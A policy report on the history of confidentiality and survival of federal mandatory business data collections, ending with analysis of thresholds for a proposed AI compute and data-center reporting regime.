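FOIA didn't exist until 1966, and early census officials worried more about other departments getting their data. In the early 1900s, the secretary of commerce and labor ordered the Census Bureau to let a sister agency that investigated large corporations see manufacturers' answers. The census director refused, and the cabinet backed him. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) recounts this episode and several others that ended less well for the statisticians.

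In 1939 the FBI proposed opening census answers to intelligence agencies. The census director, William Lane Austin, opposed the idea, and President Franklin Roosevelt agreed not to send it to Congress. After the 1940 election the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J. C. Capt, soon proposed a similar change, but it stalled in the House until the United States entered the war. Congress passed a version in March 1942 as section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act.

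Section 1402 let the secretary of commerce give any of the department's records to an agency whose head requested them in writing for use "in connection with the conduct of the war." It covered records the department had "now or hereafter," so companies that had answered the 1939 business census under a promise of secrecy later lost that protection.

Agencies made at least 31 requests in about three months, 26 of them from the War Production Board, which oversaw industrial output. The full number is unknown because the surviving files are incomplete. Anderson and Seltzer found letters about nine episodes between August 1942 and November 1945. Five were about mailing lists and four were about production at individual plants. The Treasury wanted shops' addresses so it could send them war bond posters, and the Commerce Department began supplying the lists before the treasury secretary had signed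 the required request.

The department apparently balked only once in those nine episodes. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, requested figures collected partly by the Census Bureau and partly by a business association. Officials were willing to release the bureau's figures but feared the industry would criticize them for releasing the association's, and the authority withdrew its request.

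These disclosures were legal, and most companies seem to have accepted them as part of the war effort. Congress let section 1402 lapse in March 1947. Later statisticians forgot about it so thoroughly that in 1975 a senior official said he knew of no case in which federal statisticians had broken a confidentiality pledge.

### The oil files and St. Regis

The Federal Reports Act, also passed in 1942, caused trouble for longer. This forerunner of the Paperwork Reduction Act let an agency pass confidential answers to another agency that could demand the same information under threat of criminal penalties. Statisticians expected this to save companies from filling in duplicate forms, but the Justice Department thought it applied to anything its lawyers could obtain through a grand jury subpoena.

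The department used this argument to get oil companies' answers from the Bureau of Mines, which then collected oil statistics. The survey was voluntary, and its form let a company forbid disclosure to anyone except defense agencies. In February 1957, after fuel prices rose during the Suez crisis, Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked the Interior Department for all its petroleum files, including the bureau's.

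Marling Ankeny, the bureau's director, warned that breaking the promise would endanger the survey. A few large companies produced most of the oil, so the statistics would be worthless if even one of them stopped answering. He suggested that the Justice Department subpoena the companies directly. The Interior Department supported him at first but gave in that September.

Officials at the budget office concluded they couldn't stop the transfer. One of them, Peyton Stapp, wrote that "the fewer people who know about this Interior case the better." A grand jury indicted 29 oil companies in May 1958, but a judge acquitted them in 1960 as soon as the prosecution finished its case. Anderson and Seltzer found no evidence that the bureau's data played any part in the trial.

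The Census Bureau's records were harder to obtain because Title 13 protected them. Ed Goldfield, a census official, later recalled telling investigators from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to copy the census form, put their own agency's name on it and send it to whichever companies they liked. The investigators replied that companies would be less candid with the FTC. They wanted the completed census forms because companies had answered honestly, trusting the promise of confidentiality.

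The Census Bureau had encouraged companies to keep copies of their census answers, so the FTC began to subpoena those copies instead. The St. Regis Paper Company refused to hand over its copies and faced a penalty of $100 a day, the same rate as in the law behind the Morton Salt case.

Six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with the FTC in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961). Justice Tom Clark wrote that section 9 restricted only the Commerce Department's own officials, and that promises by the president and the Census Bureau couldn't extend it. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent to "picayunish haggling" over the government's word. Clark's reading of the statute was reasonable, but it meant the Census Bureau had promised more confidentiality than the law provided.

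The dispute was already affecting the statistics. In June 1961 the census director, Richard Scammon, told the Justice Department that some of the largest companies were missing from a few of the bureau's basic series. Scammon had a reason to emphasize the damage because he wanted the subpoenas to stop, but he could count the missing reports.

Congress held hearings in 1962. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, wanted to go further than the Court and give antitrust enforcers the original census returns. Congress instead amended section 9 to make the copies a company keeps "immune from legal process" and bar their use as evidence without the company's consent, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. President Kennedy signed the amendment in October, less than a year after the ruling.

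### The Justice Department and EIA

The 1962 amendment covered only census reports. Companies' answers to the EIA had much weaker protection because Congress intended other agencies to see some of them. The June 1974 energy law lets a company claim trade secret protection against the public, but not against the attorney general or the FTC when they need the information for their duties.

Eight energy companies tried to stop this sharing after EIA ordered 27 companies to report detailed financial data on Form EIA-28. Justice Department and FTC officials had suggested questions for the form, and EIA had adopted many of them. The companies argued that EIA was collecting evidence for antitrust cases under the guise of an energy survey. In *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1979), Judge Stapleton rejected the argument. Congress had told the Energy Department to promote competition, so he considered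 data on competition to be energy data. EIA did promise to give a company ten days' notice before sharing its answers.

After an appeal failed, the Supreme Court declined to hear *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1981). Justice Lewis Powell dissented, noting that the companies had to answer 7,200 requests for information about nearly every aspect of their finances.

The conflict returned after oil prices jumped in 1989 and 1990. The Justice Department asked EIA for individual companies' data for an investigation of possible price-fixing. EIA refused, and the department initially closed its investigation without the data. But on March 20, 1991, the Justice Department's own legal office concluded that the other 1974 energy law, the Federal Energy Administration Act of May 1974, required EIA to give company data to any federal agency that requested it for official use, including law enforcement.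 This in effect settled the dispute in the department's favor, because the office's opinions normally bind the rest of the executive branch.

EIA published the ruling in its guidance for respondents. This was honest, but an oil company that read the guidance would have known that a prosecutor could obtain any number it reported.

### CIPSEA

In 2002, Congress gave statistical agencies a general way to make a binding promise of confidentiality when it passed CIPSEA as part of the E-Government Act. An agency that collects data under a CIPSEA pledge needs the respondent's informed consent to disclose it in identifiable form for a nonstatistical purpose.

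CIPSEA also dealt directly with the 1991 ruling. A provision now at 44 U.S.C. 3564 lists the energy laws that require EIA to share data and exempts data EIA has collected under such a pledge from them.

An employee or agent who knowingly and willfully discloses protected data commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The penalty gives a junior official a good reason to refuse an improper order. It deters less reliably if the order comes from the Justice Department, which would also decide whether to prosecute.

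Congress repealed and re-enacted the law in the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, which the president signed in January 2019. The pledge and the penalties stayed much the same. The new version gave statistical agencies more access to other agencies' records and set up a standard process for outside researchers to apply for access to confidential data. Researchers who get access must follow the same confidentiality rules as the agency's staff.

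CIPSEA has two limits. First, an agency has to choose to use it. EIA gave its standard pledge on nine surveys in 2018, but it still doesn't promise to use data from its power plant surveys only for statistical purposes. Form EIA-872, the proposed data center survey, would include the pledge.

CIPSEA also has no equivalent of the 1962 amendment. It restricts what agencies and their agents may do, and its main confidentiality section doesn't mention the copies that companies keep. Under the reasoning in St. Regis, the FTC could probably subpoena a cloud provider's own copy of Form EIA-872. A law that created a new survey could prevent this by including the sentence from Title 13 that protects companies' copies.

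Anderson and Seltzer doubted that officials could keep the data confidential if a powerful attorney general pressed for it. The government's chief statistician works several levels down in the White House budget office, and in 1957 the director of the Bureau of Mines lost once his superiors stopped supporting him. CIPSEA would have given him a much better legal argument. Congress can also remove protection, as it did in 2001 when it opened some confidential education data to terrorism investigations.

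### The 2025 order on information silos

*Executive Order 14243*, which President Trump signed on March 20, 2025, directs agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, data and software systems. Its stated purpose is to find waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies had 30 days to rescind or change guidance that hindered sharing.

The order applies only "to the maximum extent consistent with law," so it can't override Title 13 or CIPSEA. It has more effect where an agency's promise of confidentiality is based on its own policy. The FCC's rules on subscriber counts, for example, mainly restrict release to the public, so the agency would have little basis for refusing another federal official investigating fraud in broadband subsidies. Other agencies could get data from EIA surveys that carried no CIPSEA pledge long before the order.

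The order's purpose also limits it. Looking for a company that claimed a subsidy twice would fit that purpose, but a general study of who owns the largest computing clusters probably wouldn't. Still, the designated officials would have access to the data systems, and a company might have no way to find out what they had looked at.

In *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, Venzke (2025) warned that consolidating federal data could lead to misuse and security breaches, and could conflict with several laws. The lawsuits that followed similar data-sharing plans have concerned individuals' data. The League of Women Voters sued over the consolidation of Americans' personal records, and Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a judge let the health department share data on people who receive aid because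 the nonprofits in the case hadn't shown that recipients faced irreparable harm.

No company appears to have brought a similar case over its survey answers. A company that did might find it easier to prove harm, because the judge in the cryptocurrency mining case accepted that having to reveal proprietary information was an irreparable harm.

### What a published total can reveal

An agency can also accidentally disclose a company's answer by publishing a total. Suppose the data centers in one state draw 1,000 megawatts. The largest company draws 600, the second largest 330, and all the others together 70.

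If the agency publishes the total, the second company can subtract its own 330 and learn that the largest draws at most 670 megawatts, which is only 70 too high. Any other company would get a worse estimate, because it would have less to subtract.

Many statistical agencies use the p-percent rule to decide when to withhold a total. Under this rule, an agency withholds the total if the second-largest company could use it to estimate the largest company's figure to within p percent. The error in that estimate equals the combined figure for all the companies smaller than those two. If p is 15 and the largest company's figure is 600, the error must be at least 90. The smaller companies add up to only 70, so the agency withholds the total.

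The table applies the same rule to other states that also draw 1,000 megawatts.

| Largest company | Second largest | All others | Others must reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 330 | 70 | 90 | Withhold |
| 600 | 300 | 100 | 90 | Publish |
| 400 | 350 | 250 | 60 | Publish |
| 550 | 450 | 0 | 82.5 | Withhold |

A total for two companies always fails, because each can work out the other's figure exactly. A total for hundreds of companies can also fail if two of them dominate the industry. But a total for half a dozen companies of similar size may pass if they don't pool what they know.

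Agencies usually keep the value of p secret. In the second row, the company drawing 300 megawatts can work out that the largest company draws at most 700. If it also knew that p was 15, it could lower that limit to about 609, because the agency would have withheld the total if the largest company drew more than that.

Withholding one number often means withholding others. If the agency withheld one state's figure but published a national total of 5,000 megawatts and a combined 4,000 for the other states, anyone could subtract to find the missing 1,000, so the agency must withhold at least one more figure. Breaking the data down by state, year of construction or type of chip makes the problem worse, because each figure covers fewer companies. In an industry dominated by a few companies, the agency may be able to publish only a national total, or no figures at all.

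The largest company can help by accepting the risk to its own data, though a company that values secrecy has little reason to agree. If it did so in the first example, the agency would need to protect only the second company's 330 megawatts. The largest company could estimate that figure as at most 400, about 21 percent too high, so the total would pass.

Another solution is to add noise, changing the numbers slightly at random so that totals stay roughly right but nobody can work out an exact answer. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned this at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. They must now prefer coarsening, such as rounding or publishing a range, and withhold numbers only as a last resort. According to The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026), the Census Bureau interprets the ban as also covering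 swapping data between records and most uses of synthetic data.

Rounding protects companies' data but also hides changes in the total. If the agency rounded the state's total to the nearest 500 megawatts, it would publish 1,000 for anything between 750 and 1,250. The second company could then conclude only that the largest draws no more than 920 megawatts. But the published figure would stay the same if the state's data centers grew by 20 percent, to 1,200 megawatts. The Economic Innovation Group's *A new threat to economic data* predicts that the ban will lead the government to publish less data.

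EIA belongs to the Energy Department, so the ban doesn't apply to it, and it could still add noise to its data center totals.

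## Why did some mandatory collections last while others ended?

A promise of confidentiality can persuade companies to answer a survey, but it doesn't stop the government from dropping it. Since the 1970s, federal officials have abandoned, cut back or tried to end at least four large mandatory collections. In each case, an agency or the president made the decision. No court permanently struck down the collection, and Congress didn't repeal the law behind it.

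### The Line of Business program

By the 1970s many of the largest American manufacturers were conglomerates, which made unrelated products and published one set of accounts for all of them. A reader of those accounts couldn't tell whether a company earned its profits from tires or from chemicals. The FTC wanted separate figures for each line of business, partly to plan its antitrust enforcement. It also thought the data would encourage investment in particular industries, according to *Aluminum Company of America v. FTC* (1975), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York.

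The FTC relied on section 6 of its statute, the reporting power that the Supreme Court had upheld against the salt companies in 1950. At the time, independent agencies sent their forms to the comptroller general, who heads Congress's auditing office, instead of the White House budget office. He approved the FTC's form in May 1974 after finding that no other federal source had the information. In August 1975 the FTC ordered 450 of the country's largest manufacturers to report their financial performance for 1974.

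The form was hard to fill in because companies had to divide costs that their products shared. Suppose a company makes tires and plastic film in one building. Each business earns $8 million before $10 million of shared costs, such as rent and the managers' salaries. If the company divides those costs equally, each business shows a profit of $3 million. If it divides them by floor space, and tires take up 80 percent of the building, tires show no profit and film shows $6 million. Both methods are defensible, but only the second suggests that the film market needs more competition than the tire market.

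Alcoa, the aluminum company, sued the FTC over its Line of Business survey early in 1975. By 1977 the opponents included Goodyear and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose lawyers appeared in *In Re FTC Corporate Patterns Report Litigation* (1977) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. That case also covered a companion survey on what companies made and which businesses they had bought. The FTC won in the district court and again in the D.C. Circuit, in *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978).

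The victory didn't save the program for long. The auditing office, GAO, approved the form a fourth time so the FTC could collect data for 1977, but it told the FTC to start weighing the program's benefits against its costs. The FTC never collected a fifth year of data, and it formally ended the program in the 1980s under a chairman appointed by President Reagan. The FTC still uses Section 6 to study small groups of companies, but it has no comparable annual survey.

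### Greenhouse gas reporting

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a more explicit mandate for its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Congress ordered the original rule in a spending law for fiscal year 2008, and EPA issued it under section 114 of the Clean Air Act, according to an EPA fact sheet (2025). The spending law left the details to the agency. Since 2010, large emitters have had to calculate their emissions by methods that EPA prescribes and report them every year. The usual threshold is 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide or an equivalent amount of other greenhouse gases. About 8,200 facilities, fuel suppliers and underground storage sites report.

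In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the program's 47 source categories. For the remaining category, oil and gas, *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) would end reporting by local gas distributors and suspend it for everyone else until 2034.

EPA estimated savings of up to $2.4 billion and argued that the program, unlike its other mandatory collections under the Clean Air Act, was "not directly related to a potential regulation." Jenks and Dewey (2025), in *GHG Reporting Rule Proposal*, an analysis from Harvard Law School, call the legal argument aggressive. EPA reasons that it doesn't need the data because it isn't using them to write rules, and it dismisses other people's uses of them. If the courts accepted that reading of section 114, a later administration might need a new law to restart the program.

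EPA says its proposal would save $303 million a year. Most of the savings would come from oil and gas. An internal EPA briefing, which the National Security Archive obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, put the yearly cost of reporting for all other sources at $41 million, or roughly $7,200 for each of about 5,700 reporters. The estimates may not be fully comparable, but they suggest that EPA would permanently end the cheaper part of the program and only suspend most of the expensive part.

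The proposal drew more than 53,000 comments, according to Bracewell (2025), a law firm. Its supporters included the Attorneys General of North Dakota and 22 other states (2025) and Continental Resources, an oil producer. Environmental groups opposed it, but so did ExxonMobil, Shell, the American Petroleum Institute and the Chamber of Commerce, which had fought the FTC's program fifty years earlier.

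Oil companies had practical reasons to keep reporting their emissions to EPA. Companies that make hydrogen from natural gas could prove they qualified for a larger tax credit only through EPA's program, a consultant explained in Insurance Journal's *Why Big Oil Is Asking EPA Not to Cut its Polluter Reporting Program* (2025). Exporters also need emissions data to sell gas in Europe, which is limiting methane from imported fuel. Foreign buyers have more reason to trust figures that a company had to report to the government than figures it chose to publish itself.

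The same companies wanted to change what they reported. EPA revised the methods for estimating methane in 2024, and one industry consultant predicted that some companies' reported emissions would rise by four to ten times. The National Security Archive (2026) found that trade groups lobbied for looser methane rules while asking EPA to keep the program. If they get both, the collection will survive, but its methane figures may be less accurate.

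EPA has so far finalized only a delay. In February 2026, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (EPA, 2026) moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from March 31 to October 30 and left the rest of the proposal for later. *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift* (Jones, 2026) reported that the proposal was still pending on October 13. Unless EPA acted by October 30, companies still had to file the reports it had proposed to abolish.

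### Company ownership

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to stop criminals from hiding money behind anonymous companies. It required most small companies to give the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) the name, birth date, address and identity document number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who ultimately owned or controlled the company. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2024, and FinCEN expected more than 30 million companies to report in the first year.

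The act defines a beneficial owner, lists the facts to report, and sets penalties of $500 a day, before inflation, and up to two years in prison for willful violations. But it lets the treasury secretary exempt further classes of company. The secretary must first find, with the agreement of the attorney general and the homeland security secretary, that reports from those companies would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to law enforcement and national security.

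Small-business groups objected to the paperwork and the intrusion. One of them sued, and in March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama ruled the act unconstitutional, although judges elsewhere disagreed. The lawsuits delayed enforcement, but it was the Treasury that ended the domestic reporting duty. *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers* (Weber and Issar, 2026) explains that the Treasury exempted American companies through an interim rule in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026.

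The Treasury relied on the exemption clause, arguing that the act "expressly gives the Secretary broad authority to exempt entities," according to Thomson Reuters' *Domestic Entities Off the Hook for Beneficial Ownership Reporting Under Final Rule*. This is a bold use of the clause, since it exempts nearly everyone Congress had required to report. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still file, and they don't have to name American owners.

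FinCEN is also deleting the information Americans had already reported, as the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, a law firm's commentary, warns that the act may affect domestic companies again. A later Treasury secretary could presumably withdraw the exemption, because the statute is still in force, but FinCEN would then have to collect the deleted data again.

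### The AI reporting rule

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. Among other things, it directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models or with very large computing clusters. Congress had passed no law on the subject, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to add this reporting requirement to its regulations for industrial base surveys, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (BIS, 2024).

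The proposed rule had two thresholds, which Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) sets out:

- **Models:** training that uses more than 10^26 computational operations.
- **Clusters:** computers capable of at least 10^20 operations per second and linked by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second.

At full speed, a cluster at the second threshold would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the first. Large training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical speed. At 40 percent, the run would take about 29 days.

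Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, so they would normally have reported a training run in two successive quarters if they had planned it well ahead. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that they would also have had to answer follow-up questions. BIS wanted to know whether the models were safe, reliable and able to withstand cyberattacks, which goes well beyond the capacity and supply problems it usually studies.

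The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, just over four months after BIS published the proposal. BIS never issued a final rule. The revocation didn't change the Defense Production Act, so BIS could still have asked similar questions in an ordinary survey, but no statute required it to and the new president didn't want it to.

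### Wording and permanence

The table sets these four collections beside the four survivors.

| Collection | What Congress wrote | Does the authority expire? | Maximum penalty for not reporting | Who may see the answers | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial base surveys | A general power to study industries | Yes | $10,000 and a year in prison | Mainly the government | Running, with the authority due to expire on December 11 |
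| EIA power plant surveys | A general power to survey energy companies | No | $13,273 a day | Mostly public | Running |
| FCC Broadband Data Collection | A detailed order | No | About $25,000 per violation or per day for most providers | Coverage is public | Running |
| Census business surveys | An order for the census, permission for the other surveys | No | $500 | Sworn staff only | Running |
| Line of Business program | A general power to require reports | No | $100 a day | FTC staff, for statistics | Ended in the 1980s |
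| Greenhouse gas reporting | An order in a spending law | No | More than $100,000 a day | Mostly public | Proposal to end most of it still pending in mid-October |
| Beneficial ownership reporting | A detailed order with a power to exempt | No | $500 a day and two years in prison | Law enforcement and other authorized users | Ended for American companies |
| AI reporting rule | A general power to study industries | Yes | $10,000 and a year in prison | Mainly the government | Never took effect |

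The penalties are those in each program's own statute, with later inflation adjustments for EIA, the FCC and EPA.

The Broadband Data Collection is the best evidence that specific statutory wording protects a program. When the FCC proposed in 2026 to stop collecting data on slow services, it had to ask whether the statute allowed this. The AI rule lacked this protection because the only document that mentioned AI developers was an executive order, which the next president could revoke without Congress.

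A precise legal duty probably makes a collection harder to end, but only if the law doesn't give officials a broad power to make exceptions. The strongest example of this limit is beneficial ownership reporting. Congress specified that duty in great detail but also let the treasury secretary excuse companies from it. Precise wording also isn't always necessary for a collection to last. Congress never defined "major energy consumption," and EIA has relied on the phrase for about fifty years.

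The same reasoning helps explain why EPA's program is vulnerable. The spending law ordered EPA to issue a rule, which it did in 2009. The program's opponents can argue that Congress never told EPA to keep the rule forever. A law requiring annual reports from each facility above 25,000 tons would have been much harder to get around.

Permanent authority has clearly helped EIA, whose reporting power was partly temporary at first, but it does not fully explain which collections lasted. BIS has run industrial base surveys since 1986 under an act that Congress must keep renewing and has let lapse. The FTC's reporting power was permanent, yet its Line of Business program produced only four years of data.

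The surveys under the Defense Production Act may have lasted partly because Congress renews the act for its other powers, such as putting military orders first. Few members of Congress would have sought a renewal for the surveys alone. A collection may be more likely to last under a temporary law with powerful supporters than under a permanent law with none, although these surveys still stop whenever the act lapses.

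### Penalties, confidentiality and independence

The size of the penalties does not explain which collections lasted. Of the eight, greenhouse gas reporting has the largest penalties and the Census Bureau's surveys the smallest, yet greenhouse gas reporting is not the safest and the surveys are not the most endangered. Harsh penalties may even have hurt beneficial ownership reporting, because opponents could point out that the owner of a small family business might go to prison over a form.

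Penalties help a collection last mainly by improving the quality of its data. The FCC did little to punish false coverage claims under its older form, and the bad data helped persuade Congress to replace the form. The fines and formal challenges in the new collection gave states more reason to trust the coverage map.

The evidence that confidentiality helps collections last is similarly mixed. In support, the Census Bureau was missing reports from some large companies while the FTC was subpoenaing companies' own copies of these reports. Fear of revealing proprietary information also helped cryptocurrency miners stop EIA's 2024 survey.

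Confidentiality did not save FinCEN's ownership database, which was never open to the public, or the FTC's line-of-business program, whose data Congress had restricted to statistical use by 1980. EIA's power plant inventory and the FCC's coverage map have both lasted even though most of their contents are public.

Secrecy can also make a collection easier to erase. Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting* reports that FinCEN will carry out a one-time deletion in coordination with the National Archives. Few people outside the government have a copy they could use afterward. If EPA ended its program, researchers would still have more than a decade of published emissions reports and would immediately notice when the next year's data didn't appear.

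Agency independence may help explain why some collections lasted. In August 2025, EIA proposed to continue its electricity surveys and expand some of them. The next month, under the same president, EPA proposed to end most greenhouse gas reporting. EIA's administrator has some legal independence in collecting data, while EPA's administrator presented the proposal as a way to carry out the president's executive orders. However, the president had made climate rules a particular target, so EIA's surveys might have survived even without that independence.

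An agency's independence protects a collection from outsiders who want to end it, but not from the agency's own leaders if they lose interest. The FTC was more independent than EIA because it had several commissioners with fixed terms and didn't need the White House budget office to approve its form. It still ended the Line of Business program after its leadership changed. BIS has no special independence from the commerce secretary, but its surveys have continued under every president since Reagan.

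### Burden and users

The Line of Business program supports the idea that a heavy burden shortens a collection's life. Companies had to produce figures they didn't otherwise keep, and GAO questioned whether the benefits were worth the cost even as it approved the form again. Power plants have an easier task because most of what EIA asks about is on a label, a meter or a fuel bill.

The amount of paperwork explains much less about the other cases. Reporting to EPA costs sources outside oil and gas about $41 million a year. The Census Bureau estimates that its Annual Integrated Economic Survey costs companies about $35 million. The totals are close, but the government proposed to end the EPA collection and is continuing the Census survey. BIS expected its AI rule to apply to no more than about 15 companies, all of which could easily have spared the staff time.

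Who bears the burden of a collection may matter more than how heavy it is. Beneficial ownership reporting took each company little time, but it annoyed the owners of millions of small businesses, who live in every congressional district and have effective trade associations. A few very large companies would get less sympathy for having to file reports, but they can afford better lobbyists, so a collection limited to them isn't necessarily more likely to last.

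The FCC's map has the most obvious users. Broadband grants depended on it, so governors, internet providers and rural residents would all have complained if the data had stopped. The AI rule, by contrast, had not yet produced any data, and nobody outside the government had built a tax credit, grant program or research project around its reports.

Yet a collection can end even when its data is useful. Investigators had wanted the ownership database for years because tracing the person behind a shell company can take them months, and Congress created it largely for them. But they were fewer and less vocal than the small businesses that had to file, and working for the government made it harder for them to oppose the Treasury's decision in public.

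EPA's program has influential users, but it isn't yet clear whether they will save it. EPA extended the 2025 reporting deadline in response to comments on its proposal, but after 13 months it had not finalized the rest of the proposal. The delay may reflect the oil industry's objections, or just the time needed to answer 53,000 comments. Some supporters of repeal say that users' reliance on the data shouldn't count at all. Furchtgott-Roth argued in a comment published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that nobody had a legitimate reliance interest that should stop EPA.

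The government can also make users less dependent on a collection before ending it. Companies that store captured carbon underground had used EPA's program to support their tax credits. The Treasury arranged for them to claim the credit for 2025 with a certificate from an independent engineer or geologist instead. The certificates remove one of the companies' most urgent reasons to defend the program, although the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, doubts that they will be as consistent as the EPA reports.

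### How much eight cases can show

None of the seven explanations fits all eight cases. Perhaps the most important factor is whether the people with the power to stop a collection wanted to. The FTC's leaders, the treasury secretary and President Trump all did, and each could act without a new law. EPA's administrator is trying to do the same. BIS and EIA could also have dropped many of their surveys without asking Congress, but didn't. The power to end a collection is therefore a threat mainly when the collection becomes a political target.

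Eight collections are too few to test these explanations properly, because seven features that can each be present or absent make 128 possible combinations. Several features also occur together. The Broadband Data Collection, for example, has a detailed statute, public data, an independent commission and billions of dollars in grants that depended on its map. Its survival can't show which of these mattered most, or whether any of them would have been enough alone.

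The selection of cases is another problem. The four survivors are well known partly because they survived, and the other four partly because their opponents won or came close. Many small collections probably ended when an agency let their control numbers expire, and nobody wrote about them. A fair test would follow every mandatory form in use in a given year, such as 1980.

The cases also differ in age. The Broadband Data Collection began only in 2022 and has not yet outlasted a president determined to end it. Three of the four ended or endangered programs ran into trouble in 2025 under the same administration, which was cutting regulation across the government, so they might be better counted as one event than as three. A future administration could have quite different targets, including some collections that now look safe.

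Beneficial ownership reporting shows that a detailed statute, severe penalties and strict confidentiality do not guarantee that a collection will last. The industrial base surveys show that a collection can last for decades without permanent authority. But these cases cannot show how much any feature improves the odds of lasting, since a detailed statute or a group of loyal users may help a great deal and still sometimes fail.

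## Which features could a compute reporting regime borrow, and which would not transfer?

Older federal programs offer models for most features of a compute reporting law, but nearly all of those models would need changes to cover computing clusters and training runs. Drafters also have to choose features without knowing how much each one helps a data collection program last.

### What the reports would be for

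The best-developed case for mandatory reporting concerns the power grid. In a June 2026 paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, Maksimov asks Congress to order and fund an EIA survey that separates the electricity used for training from the electricity used for inference (running a finished model to answer users). Grid operators need to know which to expect, because a site's demand can jump or fall in less than a second during training, while inference draws steadier power that follows users' daily habits. In Virginia, a voltage fluctuation caused 60 data centers to switch to their own generators at once, and operators had to cut power plants' output quickly to prevent wider outages.

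Companies disclose little of this voluntarily. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of 13 large operators in which only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware, so researchers have to estimate national demand from equipment shipments. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers will use between 521 and 843 terawatt-hours in 2030. The gap between those figures is almost twice what data centers used in 2023. The central estimate rises from 649 to 782 terawatt-hours if AI servers are assumed to work harder, which is something their operators know, and to draw more power when idle.

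Separating training from inference would also help a government that wants to know who can train the most powerful models, but the line between them is blurry. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding good results, and the attempts are a form of inference. A form that offered only two categories, training and inference, would therefore get inconsistent answers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing power. It counts the task attempts as internal inference and separately marks customer conversations that feed back into training.

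### The threshold in numbers

A compute reporting regime could base its threshold on a site's IT design capacity, much as EIA's power plant inventory uses generators' nameplate capacity, because the owner has to settle the design capacity before ordering the power equipment.

But this measures electricity, and a law about AI training is concerned with computation. The number of chips a run needs is its total operations divided by what one chip completes:

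chips = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × seconds)

Suppose a developer wants to complete 10^26 operations, the model threshold in the 2024 proposed rule, in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Its chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of NVIDIA's H100, and achieve 40 percent of that in practice. Each chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in that time, so the run needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, the chips draw 48 megawatts. One megawatt supports fewer than 700 of these chips, which would need almost 12 years to finish the run.

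A newer chip changes the result considerably. NVIDIA lists 40,000 of its Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. Their speed depends on precision, the number of bits they use for each number. The table uses the same 90 days and 40 percent utilization.

| Chip and precision | Chips for 10^26 operations | Power for that run | Operations from 1 MW | Operations from 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
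| Older chip, 16-bit | 32,000 | 48 MW | 2 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 8,000 | 20 MW | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1,840 | 4.6 MW | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 920 | 2.3 MW | 4.4 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^27 |

Forty percent is probably too high at the lower precisions, because developers keep some of the calculation at 16 bits and the chips spend more time waiting for data. But even at 20 percent, the 8-bit run would need only about 9 megawatts.

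### What each line would catch

The one-megawatt threshold in EIA's proposed Form EIA-872 would cover any single site that could finish such a run in 90 days. It would also cover many sites that never train a large model, since most of the 1,400 expected filers presumably run websites, company databases and other ordinary services.

The 50-megawatt threshold in the mid-Atlantic grid's large-load registry appears to suit the older chip, but only by coincidence. A site of Rubin chips just below the threshold could finish the run at 8-bit precision in under nine days.

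A developer could easily avoid a high threshold by dividing a run among several sites. If it placed the older chips in three buildings of 16 megawatts each, none would reach a 50-megawatt threshold. All three would exceed a one-megawatt threshold, but their entries would look unrelated to an official unless the form asked which sites work together. To stay below one megawatt everywhere, the developer would need 49 sites with the older chips, but only five with Rubin chips at 8-bit precision. Training across distant sites is harder because the chips must exchange data constantly, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes it as increasingly successful and a problem for inspectors looking for hidden clusters.

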